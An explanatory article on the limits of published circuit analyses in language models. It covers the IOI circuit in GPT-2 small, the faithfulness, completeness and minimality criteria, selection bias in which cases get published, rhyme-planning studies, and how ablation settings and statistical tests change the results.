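# The limits of published circuit analyses: selected cases, missing routes and scale

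## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, the procedure that turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of the published work is circuit analysis. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the analysts, produces one given behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Circuits are appealing because even a small language model has too many parts for anyone to follow one by one, while a circuit may have a few dozen. How much a circuit should be trusted depends on exactly what the analysts claim about it and how they tested that claim.

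### The model as a graph

Circuit analyses of language models nearly always concern transformers, the architecture of current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token position. Most later work describes what happens to these numbers in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the list the residual stream. The stream starts as a numerical code for the token, and every component reads from it and adds its output, so the stream is a running sum and does no computing itself.

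The components are attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process information within one position. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next token.

An attention head does two separable jobs. It determines which positions to take information from, and it moves that information to the current position. For the first job, it compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position up to that point, and it gives more weight to (or "attends" more to) positions that match better. The information it moves is a "value" computed at the source position. An earlier component can therefore influence the head through the head's queries, keys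 or values, and circuit analysts try to find out which.

Because each component adds its output to a shared sum, what an early component writes stays available to every later one unless something deletes it. Elhage and colleagues describe this as "virtual weights" that link any pair of layers. The model can therefore be treated as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph.

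Analysts can also trace circuits through single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that often matches a recognisable concept, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets these directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since reading off one feature picks up traces of others. Interference stays low when features are rare, because few are active on the same input. The units on a circuit graph may therefore not be the units in which the model computes,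 and a head that belongs to a circuit may also carry features unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Some researchers now draw circuits between features for this reason, but the best-known analyses use heads and blocks.

### Finding a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified a common workflow in how several teams had found circuits. The analyst picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric, and then chooses the graph's level of detail. Next, the analyst intervenes on the model repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Finally, the analyst interprets the remaining parts, and usually goes through the whole cycle more than once.

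The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this behaviour because it occurs in real language use and because a simple procedure would solve it: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. They generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

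Researchers next write corrupted prompts, which resemble the clean ones but lack whatever drives the behaviour. Here they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The prompt is still grammatical but no longer has a single sensible answer. Comparing the two prompts reveals only components that respond to the difference between them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts locates components that deal with the person, but misses any that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts require one. Both IOI prompts likewise call for a name, so the analysis covers which name the model picks but not how it determines that the answer should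 be a name.

The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one (here, Mary's minus John's). Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the mean probability of the right name was 49%, with the rest spread over other possible next words.

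In activation patching, the analyst runs the model on one of the two prompts and saves its activations, then runs it on the other and overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to explain why the two can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B feed it correctly. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both, but denoising just one doesn't restore it. If C instead needs only one of A and B, denoising either restores the behaviour, but noising them one at a time has no effect because the other is still sufficient.

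Ablation is a blunter method than patching, in which the analyst replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues used averages after zeros gave noisy results. They averaged each head's output over corrupted prompts built on the same template, so that an ablated head still transmitted whatever is constant across such sentences and lost only what varies, chiefly the names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of replacement value can greatly change a circuit's score.

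Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit by working backwards from the output, using a refinement they call path patching. To see which heads act directly on the logits, they replaced one head's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt, froze all other heads at their clean activations, let the MLP blocks recompute, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that feed the queries of the first three, found four more, and in another round traced what feeds the values of those four. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes by where each head attends and what it writes.

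| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so signal the same repetition by another route |
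| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers, then take over |

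Each label rests on separate experiments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The name movers are well supported. Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence is weaker for heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns Wang and colleagues describe as fuzzy.

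The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where "John" first appeared, and the three-step procedure does not specify which. In one of these experiments, Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences that reversed one, the other or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is +1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, so position had more than twice the effect of the name. Reversing both signals lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model favoured "John".

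All this took a lot of work, but software can now do the searching. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works back from the output to the input and tests each edge in turn. It replaces the activation flowing along the edge with the corrupted one, and removes the edge if the model's output shifts by less than a threshold. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the loss, averaged over several blends of the two inputs. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. Both methods return a subgraph, and a person still has to work out what its parts do.

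### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to grade the result. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference over the IOI prompts, so F(M) is the ordinary score of 3.56. To get F(C), the analysts run the whole model on clean prompts but ablate every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. C∖K is the circuit with the set of heads K also ablated.

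Faithfulness is the gap between the two scores:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, since the circuit's logit difference is 3.10 and the model's is 3.56. The often-quoted figure of 87% is the ratio of the two. The odds of "Mary" over "John" are about 35 to 1 in the full model and about 22 to 1 in the circuit. Later work often rescales the measure. Hanna and colleagues compute (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A result of 0 means the circuit does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts, and 1 means full recovery. They look for circuits that keep 1 to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85%.

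A good faithfulness score shows only that, under this form of ablation, the circuit lacks nothing that the average behaviour on these prompts depends on. The circuit can still contain idle parts, since the full model is perfectly faithful to itself. An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit does badly, and the score can't reveal a second route that the analysts failed to include. Wang and colleagues show how weak the criterion is on its own by testing a naive circuit that omits the negative and backup name movers and a few other heads. Going by their description, it has 13 heads, half the full set, yet its gap was only 0.1, if anything better than the 0.46 of the circuit they defend.

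All twelve MLP blocks stayed intact during the test, because Wang and colleagues restricted the analysis to attention heads. When they ablated every MLP block after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. The 87% is therefore the result for 26 heads together with all the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks' role in the task for future work.

Completeness is the answer to the hidden second route. Imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. An analyst who finds only C₁ will get an excellent faithfulness score. The omission comes to light when the analyst damages circuit and model in the same way: with C₁ ablated, the proposed circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with C₂. The criterion generalises this. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

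|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Circuit and model must match when intact and must also degrade alike.

Completeness is hard to test because the definition covers every subset of the circuit's heads. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and more if token positions are treated separately. Wang and colleagues therefore tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added heads one at a time to make the score as bad as possible. Their circuit passed on the first two kinds of subset but failed on the greedy search. Because a single bad subset makes a circuit incomplete, a circuit that passes on every sampled subset could still be incomplete. The full model also passes this test trivially, so the test can't show whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts.

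Surplus parts are the business of minimality. For every head v in the circuit there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In words: once K is gone, taking v away as well must make a real difference. The set K is there because of redundancy, since a head with three near-copies may look useless until the copies are out of the way. Head 8.10 shows how this works. With the other three S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit still scores 1.01; ablating 8.10 too brings it down to 0.24. The difference of 0.77 is about a fifth of the model's original logit difference.

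This test is lenient because the analyst may choose K freely and needs only one choice that gives a large effect. There is also no fixed threshold for "large". Wang and colleagues accept any effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. They include heads 9.0 and 11.9 because these move the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after the circuit's other name-moving heads have been removed. A pass shows that each part has a measurable effect for at least one choice of K, but not that the circuit is the smallest that would work. Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit papers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit.

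One row of the table of minimality results also appears inconsistent with the faithfulness result. For head 9.9 the set K is empty, so the starting value should be F(C), the score of the intact circuit. The table gives 2.62, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10. At 2.62, the circuit would recover about 74% of the model's logit difference instead of 87%. The two numbers may come from different samples or settings, but Wang and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

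### What the tests can support

Papers on circuits tend to shift, without saying so, between three claims that need different evidence: that a part of the model matters for a behaviour, that it is sufficient for the behaviour, and that it is how the model produces the behaviour.

The easiest claim to establish is that a part matters. Researchers ablate the part or patch in corrupted activations, then check whether the behaviour suffers. But a part can matter without doing anything specific to the task. Ablating the first MLP block of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the IOI logit difference. This large effect does not show that the block has anything to do with choosing between names, because the block might do some general processing that all later layers depend on.

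Faithfulness measures sufficiency, and the 87% is evidence only about this claim. Many researchers now include sufficiency in the definition of a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, and they acknowledge that the circuit found then depends on the method. Sufficiency also always depends on which other parts of the model the analyst left running. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring that neuron's clean output in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back. The neuron is sufficient in this sense only because its restored output already reflects the information the head copied,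 so an analyst who relied on this test alone would miss the copying step.

The claim about how the model performs the task goes beyond necessity and sufficiency to what each part computes, what passes between the parts and in what order. A subgraph could be necessary and sufficient even if the explanation of how it works was wrong. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that the two usual criteria reveal little about whether a circuit consistently captures how a model performs a task. Support for the explanation has to come from experiments on the parts' roles, like the one that separated position from name, or from testing its predictions on new inputs.

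Wang and colleagues tested one such prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. With a control sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is evidence for the role of duplicate detection, but Wang and colleagues concede that the examples are simple enough that someone could have come up with them without knowing the circuit. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the analysis of the ordinary prompts does not cover.

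## How tasks and examples are selected

Every test of the IOI circuit so far used a behaviour and a set of prompts that Wang and colleagues picked. All circuit analysts choose a behaviour, prompts to represent it, the part of the mechanism they will try to explain and, once the work is done, which cases to publish. These choices limit what a reader can learn from a published circuit about everything the analysts left out, though they don't make the circuit wrong.

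Selection can mislead in two easily confused ways. Cherry-picking is choosing among results, as when an analyst traces forty prompts and publishes the three that came out well. This makes a method look more successful than it is, and an analyst who tries enough explanations will find some that fit by luck. The streetlight effect is choosing questions that the available tools can answer. Publishing every attempt would fix cherry-picking but not the streetlight effect, because the hard questions were never tried. A team could honestly report a 90% success rate, but the figure would apply only to the kind of question the team thought worth trying.

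### The behaviour and its prompts

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, accused circuit research of cherry-picking. His main example came from earlier research on image models, in which Chris Olah and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The published pictures were easy to describe, but Casper found random ones from a deep layer of another network much harder to make out. He raised a similar objection to the first published circuits. A large network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks. The analysts had presented a few that made sense, but they had not corrected statistically for how many they could have examined. Casper also worried that a field that judges methods by their best examples will develop methods that do well in the best case.

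Casper also complained that the tasks were toy problems. One well-known circuit detects curves in images by building edges out of pixels and curves out of edges, which is an unsurprising method. He thought the IOI task was narrower than its name suggests. In one of his test sentences, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the three-step procedure would output "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The model can therefore identify indirect objects in sentences that the proposed procedure gets wrong.

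Casper added that the papers did not explain in detail how they had chosen their tasks, so readers could not rule out that researchers had tried several and kept the one that worked. Wang and colleagues did give reasons for choosing IOI, but Casper objected to one of them, that a simple procedure would solve the task. When a task has an obvious solution, the analyst can guess the mechanism in advance, but people use neural networks mostly for problems where nobody can write the solution down.

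Casper called the research valuable and accepted that the methods had characterised something, even if it was as simple as curve detection. He thought the curve work, and a study of a small network trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), left little doubt about how those networks worked. But he did not think such results should make anyone confident about harder cases.

Researchers have a sensible reason to choose easy tasks. As Conmy and colleagues explain, a circuit for a clearly defined behaviour is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. But in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, under the label "Streetlight Interpretability", Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that researchers deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, and that this gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find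 a circuit for an arbitrary task. They add that attempts on arbitrary circuits have been less successful, though they cite only one such attempt. Their statement carries weight because the paper's authors include not only Casper but also Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who have produced some of the best-known circuit work.

Sharkey and colleagues also doubt that analysts should start from human-defined tasks. A good average score can hide prompts on which a circuit does badly, so they suggest studying the model itself to learn how its computation is divided. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that researchers who build a dataset for a task usually assume that one mechanism accounts for the whole dataset.

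Practical constraints have a similar effect. Activation patching needs a corrupted version of every clean prompt. Swapping a name in a template is easy, but it is much less clear how to corrupt a request to summarise a contract. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, the difficulty of building well-formed pairs has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a standard set of tasks. The choice of corrupted prompt also largely defines the task under study, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*.

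The model must also be able to do the task. Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It got 92% of the IOI prompts right and no more than 10% on any of the others. A researcher studying GPT-2 small therefore has few behaviours to choose from, and IOI is one of them. Because researchers choose tasks the model performs well, most circuits describe how models succeed and are less useful for explaining why they fail.

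### The part explained and the cases published

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give the fullest account of how researchers selected their own examples. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. Each graph maps how features in an approximate copy of the model influence each other and the output on one prompt. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

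This is unusually candid and much more useful than saying nothing, but the quarter is a rough figure, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify. They built the method, judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying insight", and chose prompts that interested them, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower. A success also doesn't mean that they explained the whole computation. They write that even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

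Lindsey and colleagues also left parts of the successful cases out, partly as a matter of taste. They concentrated on "interesting" circuits and set aside the "boring" ones, which often make up a large fraction of the graph. When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features seem to represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, and many others only make a number more likely as the next token. The model could not do the sum without these features, but they don't explain which number it outputs. Omitting them is reasonable when the aim is to explain that choice, but it would matter to a reader who wanted to know everything the answer depends on.

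In another of their cases, the simplified diagram leaves out something more relevant, a shortcut to the answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". The analysis focuses on this two-step route, but the same graph also has direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues say that the two-step reasoning coexists with this shortcut, but anyone who remembers only the simplified diagram will think the model always reasons through Texas.

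Most papers also present only the final explanation and omit how analysts arrived at it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers guess what a component does, design an experiment to test the guess, and revise it until they are satisfied. If a paper leaves out this process, readers may not be able to tell an explanation that survived one test from one that replaced nine failed explanations.

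Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of intervening on them, and they tried to run the follow-up experiments only after settling on a case. If they kept to this, they chose cases because the graph looked informative, and the experiments were a separate check. That makes the published mechanisms less likely to be flukes, but it does not make the cases typical. Lindsey and colleagues also believe that the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they call this a subjective judgement because they neither registered hypotheses in advance nor ran a blinded comparison.

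### What a success rate leaves open

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a team traces 400 prompts and can explain 100 of them, and that 80 of those 100 show a certain mechanism. How common is the mechanism among all 400? The tempting answer is 80%, but that assumes the 300 unexplained prompts are like the explained ones. If none of the 300 involves the mechanism, the share is 80/400, or 20%. If all of them do, it is 380/400, or 95%. In general,

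share = 0.20 + 0.75q

where q is the unknown share among the unexplained prompts.

The value of q may differ from 80% in either direction, depending on the mechanism. One that works through a few clearly labelled features makes a prompt easier to explain and so would be rarer among the failures, while one that involves many small contributions makes a prompt harder to explain and would be more common there. Tracing another 400 prompts with the same tool would hardly help determine q, because about three quarters of those would go unexplained too.

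The team needs a second method that works on prompts where the first one failed. The team could draw 60 of the 300 at random and test each for the mechanism by intervening on the model directly. If 15 of the 60 showed it, q would be about 25% and the share among all 400 about 39%. With a 95% allowance for sampling error, the range would shrink from 20–95% to roughly 30–48%. The team should also try the second method on the 80 prompts known to show the mechanism. If it detected the mechanism in only half of them, it would probably miss many other cases too, and 39% would be too low. Any unclear result would widen the range again.

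Anthropic's results on poetry have a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku often seems to pick a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, they suggest, the model may not have planned, or their tool may have lacked features for the words it planned. If the detected plans are all real, the model planned in somewhere between about half and all of these poems, and the graphs alone can't narrow that range.

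More recent work makes the missing numbers easier to report. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features, a task that takes a person one to two hours for a fully annotated graph. The automated version costs about five cents for a small graph. They wrote 100 questions modelled on the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and ran them on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their method found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, a person found relevant features that the method had missed, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely. Patel and colleagues counted every prompt, so their results are much better evidence than a single example that the model represents the intermediate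 step throughout this family of questions. However, this family is one of the most studied in the field.

They also tried an open-ended search over 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those whose next word was too predictable. A language model rated the resulting graphs for interest, and people reviewed the top 10 and found two worth showing. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so this result doesn't establish that 0.2% of the graphs are interesting. The rating presumably ranked the better graphs higher, but reviewing a random sample of the rest would show how many it missed.

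### Existence proofs, small models and unstudied tasks

Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. Selection is mostly harmless for that purpose, because a single well-tested case can show that a language model can plan a rhyme in advance, however many other prompts the analysts tried first. The poem case was well tested. Given a first line about a man who grabs a carrot, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

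Finding a mechanism in some examples doesn't show how common it is, and a mechanism may be present even when a search fails to find it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing safety audits, that there is a significant chance their method would miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

A general claim about planning needs more than one case. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. It also produced a rhyme, "habit", but they found no feature that both represented this word in advance and shaped the words leading up to it. They concluded that the model had improvised. They then applied their method to the first 60 programming problems that the model could solve, and found planning on some and improvisation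 on others. Taking the first 60 is a simple protection against cherry-picking, because it fixes the selection before anyone knows which problems will make good examples.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the original evidence as a small number of persuasive examples from one closed model that outsiders can't check. They built a set of 1,050 first lines from 10 rhyme families and tested 23 open models. In each model, they could change the rhyme by altering the activations at the last word of the first line, and the words leading up to the rhyme often changed to fit it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, at least from a billion parameters upwards. This seems to conflict with the result for Gemma-2-2B, but the two studies looked for different things. Nainani and colleagues required a representation of a particular future word, while Maar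 and colleagues mainly measured control over the rhyming sound. A small model could track the sound from the start and choose the word only at the end.

The location of the plan in the original case turned out to be less general. Claude 3.5 Haiku held its plan at the line break, but intervening there had a pronounced effect in only two of the model types that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 generated couplets to train and test probes, simple classifiers that try to read the rhyming word from a model's activations. It likewise found that signs of a plan at the line break appear as models get larger. The original case supplied a good hypothesis, but researchers needed larger samples to learn which parts of it recur across models.

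Defenders of toy tasks compare small models to laboratory animals. Biologists know that mice differ from people, but study them because they can control the conditions and intervene freely. A small network trained on a known algorithm offers similar advantages. Researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether their method finds it. They may also not need to select prompts. Conmy and colleagues note that earlier studies had worked out a small model's behaviour on every input in its training distribution, but they considered this intractable for language models.

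Such a network may even be a better subject than a language model studied on a few templates. In a language model, features and circuits that are inactive on the templates may overlap with the circuit under study and become active on other text, so an explanation that looked complete on the templates could be misleading. The small network leaves less behaviour unexamined. But a network with spare capacity may not use superposition, which is one of the main reasons language models are hard to interpret. Success on the small network shows that a method can work under favourable conditions, but whether the method or mechanism carries over to a large model has to be tested there.

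A direct response to the streetlight effect is to choose tasks because nobody has studied them. Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four tasks in MIB, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, for this reason. One consists of simple made-up questions with four options, such as what colour a box is when the prompt has just said that it is brown. The other is ARC, a collection of school science questions. They included the remaining two tasks, IOI and arithmetic, because researchers have studied them extensively. Mueller and colleagues worry that researchers who keep returning to the same tasks will end up with methods tuned to those tasks. They also keep part of the test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

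MIB widens the sample of tasks, but by less than its selection rule suggests. Mueller and colleagues cite three earlier studies of multiple-choice answering, so only ARC was new to circuit research. Both of the newer tasks are also convenient to study, because the answer is a single letter and an analyst can make a corrupted prompt by reordering the options. The circuit part of the benchmark scores how well a method's subgraphs of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to explain what the subgraphs do. A high score on ARC would therefore be evidence that automated search works beyond the familiar examples, but it would not show that a person could understand what the search had found, which Casper expected to be the difficult part.

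## How far the result depends on the analyst's settings

After choosing the model, the behaviour and the prompts, an analyst must still decide what to ablate, what to replace it with and how to measure the effect. These choices often change the faithfulness score, and researchers make them differently. Miller and colleagues compared seven published analyses, including the IOI one, and found that no two had used the same combination of settings.

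### The choices behind one score

| Choice | Common options | Why it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges) | Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average over many prompts (mean), or the value from one corrupted prompt (resample) | Zero deletes everything, a mean keeps whatever all the prompts share, and a resampled value brings in information from the other prompt |
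| Token positions | All positions, or only some | A head may do relevant work at positions the analysts left out |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | When analysts repair a run by restoring whole components, clean information can also travel along connections outside the circuit |
| Metric | Logit difference, share of right answers, probability of the right answer, and others | A shift in the logits may or may not change which answer comes out on top |
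| Threshold | How large an effect must be to count | A lower threshold gives a larger circuit |

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and distinguishing between token positions. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with these settings changed. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. With token positions distinguished, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is odd, because an edge test also cuts connections between the circuit's heads that Wang and colleagues had not included. Perhaps some of those connections had been lowering the score, as the negative name movers do. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges, so the edge test matches their claim most closely.

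Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were ablated. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered it. Some combinations of settings scored below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Miller and colleagues think scores like these would have made the original analysts much less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

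The score depends even on details that few readers would think to check. Wang and colleagues computed their means from about seven corrupted prompts per template, and the score rises steadily as that number grows. The score is also higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than when it comes second.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives a substantially higher figure for their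 circuit.

The percentages vary widely between individual prompts. A few reach tens of thousands, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts is close to zero, but the spread is wide even without these outliers. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they suggest that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

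They found similar problems with two other circuits. One is from a four-layer model and fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions (the "docstring" task). Its edge-level score was much better with means than with resampling. The score dropped when the test distinguished token positions, which suggests that the circuit also matters at positions the analysts had not listed. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and the choice between means and resampling made a large difference here too. Replacing everything with means leaves the model at chance, with about a third of its answers right. Resampling leaves it with none right, because the replacement values always come from a player of a different sport. This doesn't refute the original analysts, who were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the whole circuit.

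### When the settings define the task

Some of this variation is legitimate, because different settings measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the right circuit in advance. One such model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". To do this, an attention head uses each letter's position, which it gets through an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge looks unnecessary. The edge becomes essential under zero ablation, which deletes the information.

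Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their reference circuit, but they tested search methods that used resampling, so the methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation, and adapted two of the methods to work with edges, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. Zero ablation is appropriate if the analyst wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. An analyst who takes that for granted and wants to explain only which name the model outputs would use mean ablation.

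This partly defends the 87%, which could be a fair answer to one specific question. The defence doesn't extend to the number of prompts used to compute a mean or the order of averaging and dividing, because these are not part of the task that GPT-2 small performs.

### Six circuits put to statistical tests

A score also needs something to compare it with, since 87% sounds high but could be easy to reach. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned three ideals into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, contain everything the behaviour depends on, and have no unnecessary edges.

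To test whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, Shi and colleagues compared it with the full model one input at a time. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time, and they accepted anything from 40% to 60%. To test localisation, they knocked out the circuit and checked whether the performance of the rest of the model was still statistically related to that of the full model. To test minimality, they needed useless edges for comparison, so they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. Each edge in the original circuit had to matter more than 90% of the added edges did, and the circuit failed if even one clearly did not.

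The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. Those four were IOI, docstring, "greater-than" (completing a span of years) and induction, in which a small model continues a repeated sequence, such as adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

| Circuit | Model | Preserves behaviour | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Tracr | Yes | Yes | Yes |
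| Proportion of "x" | Tracr | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction | Two-layer transformer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | Four-layer transformer | No | No | Yes |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | No | No | No |

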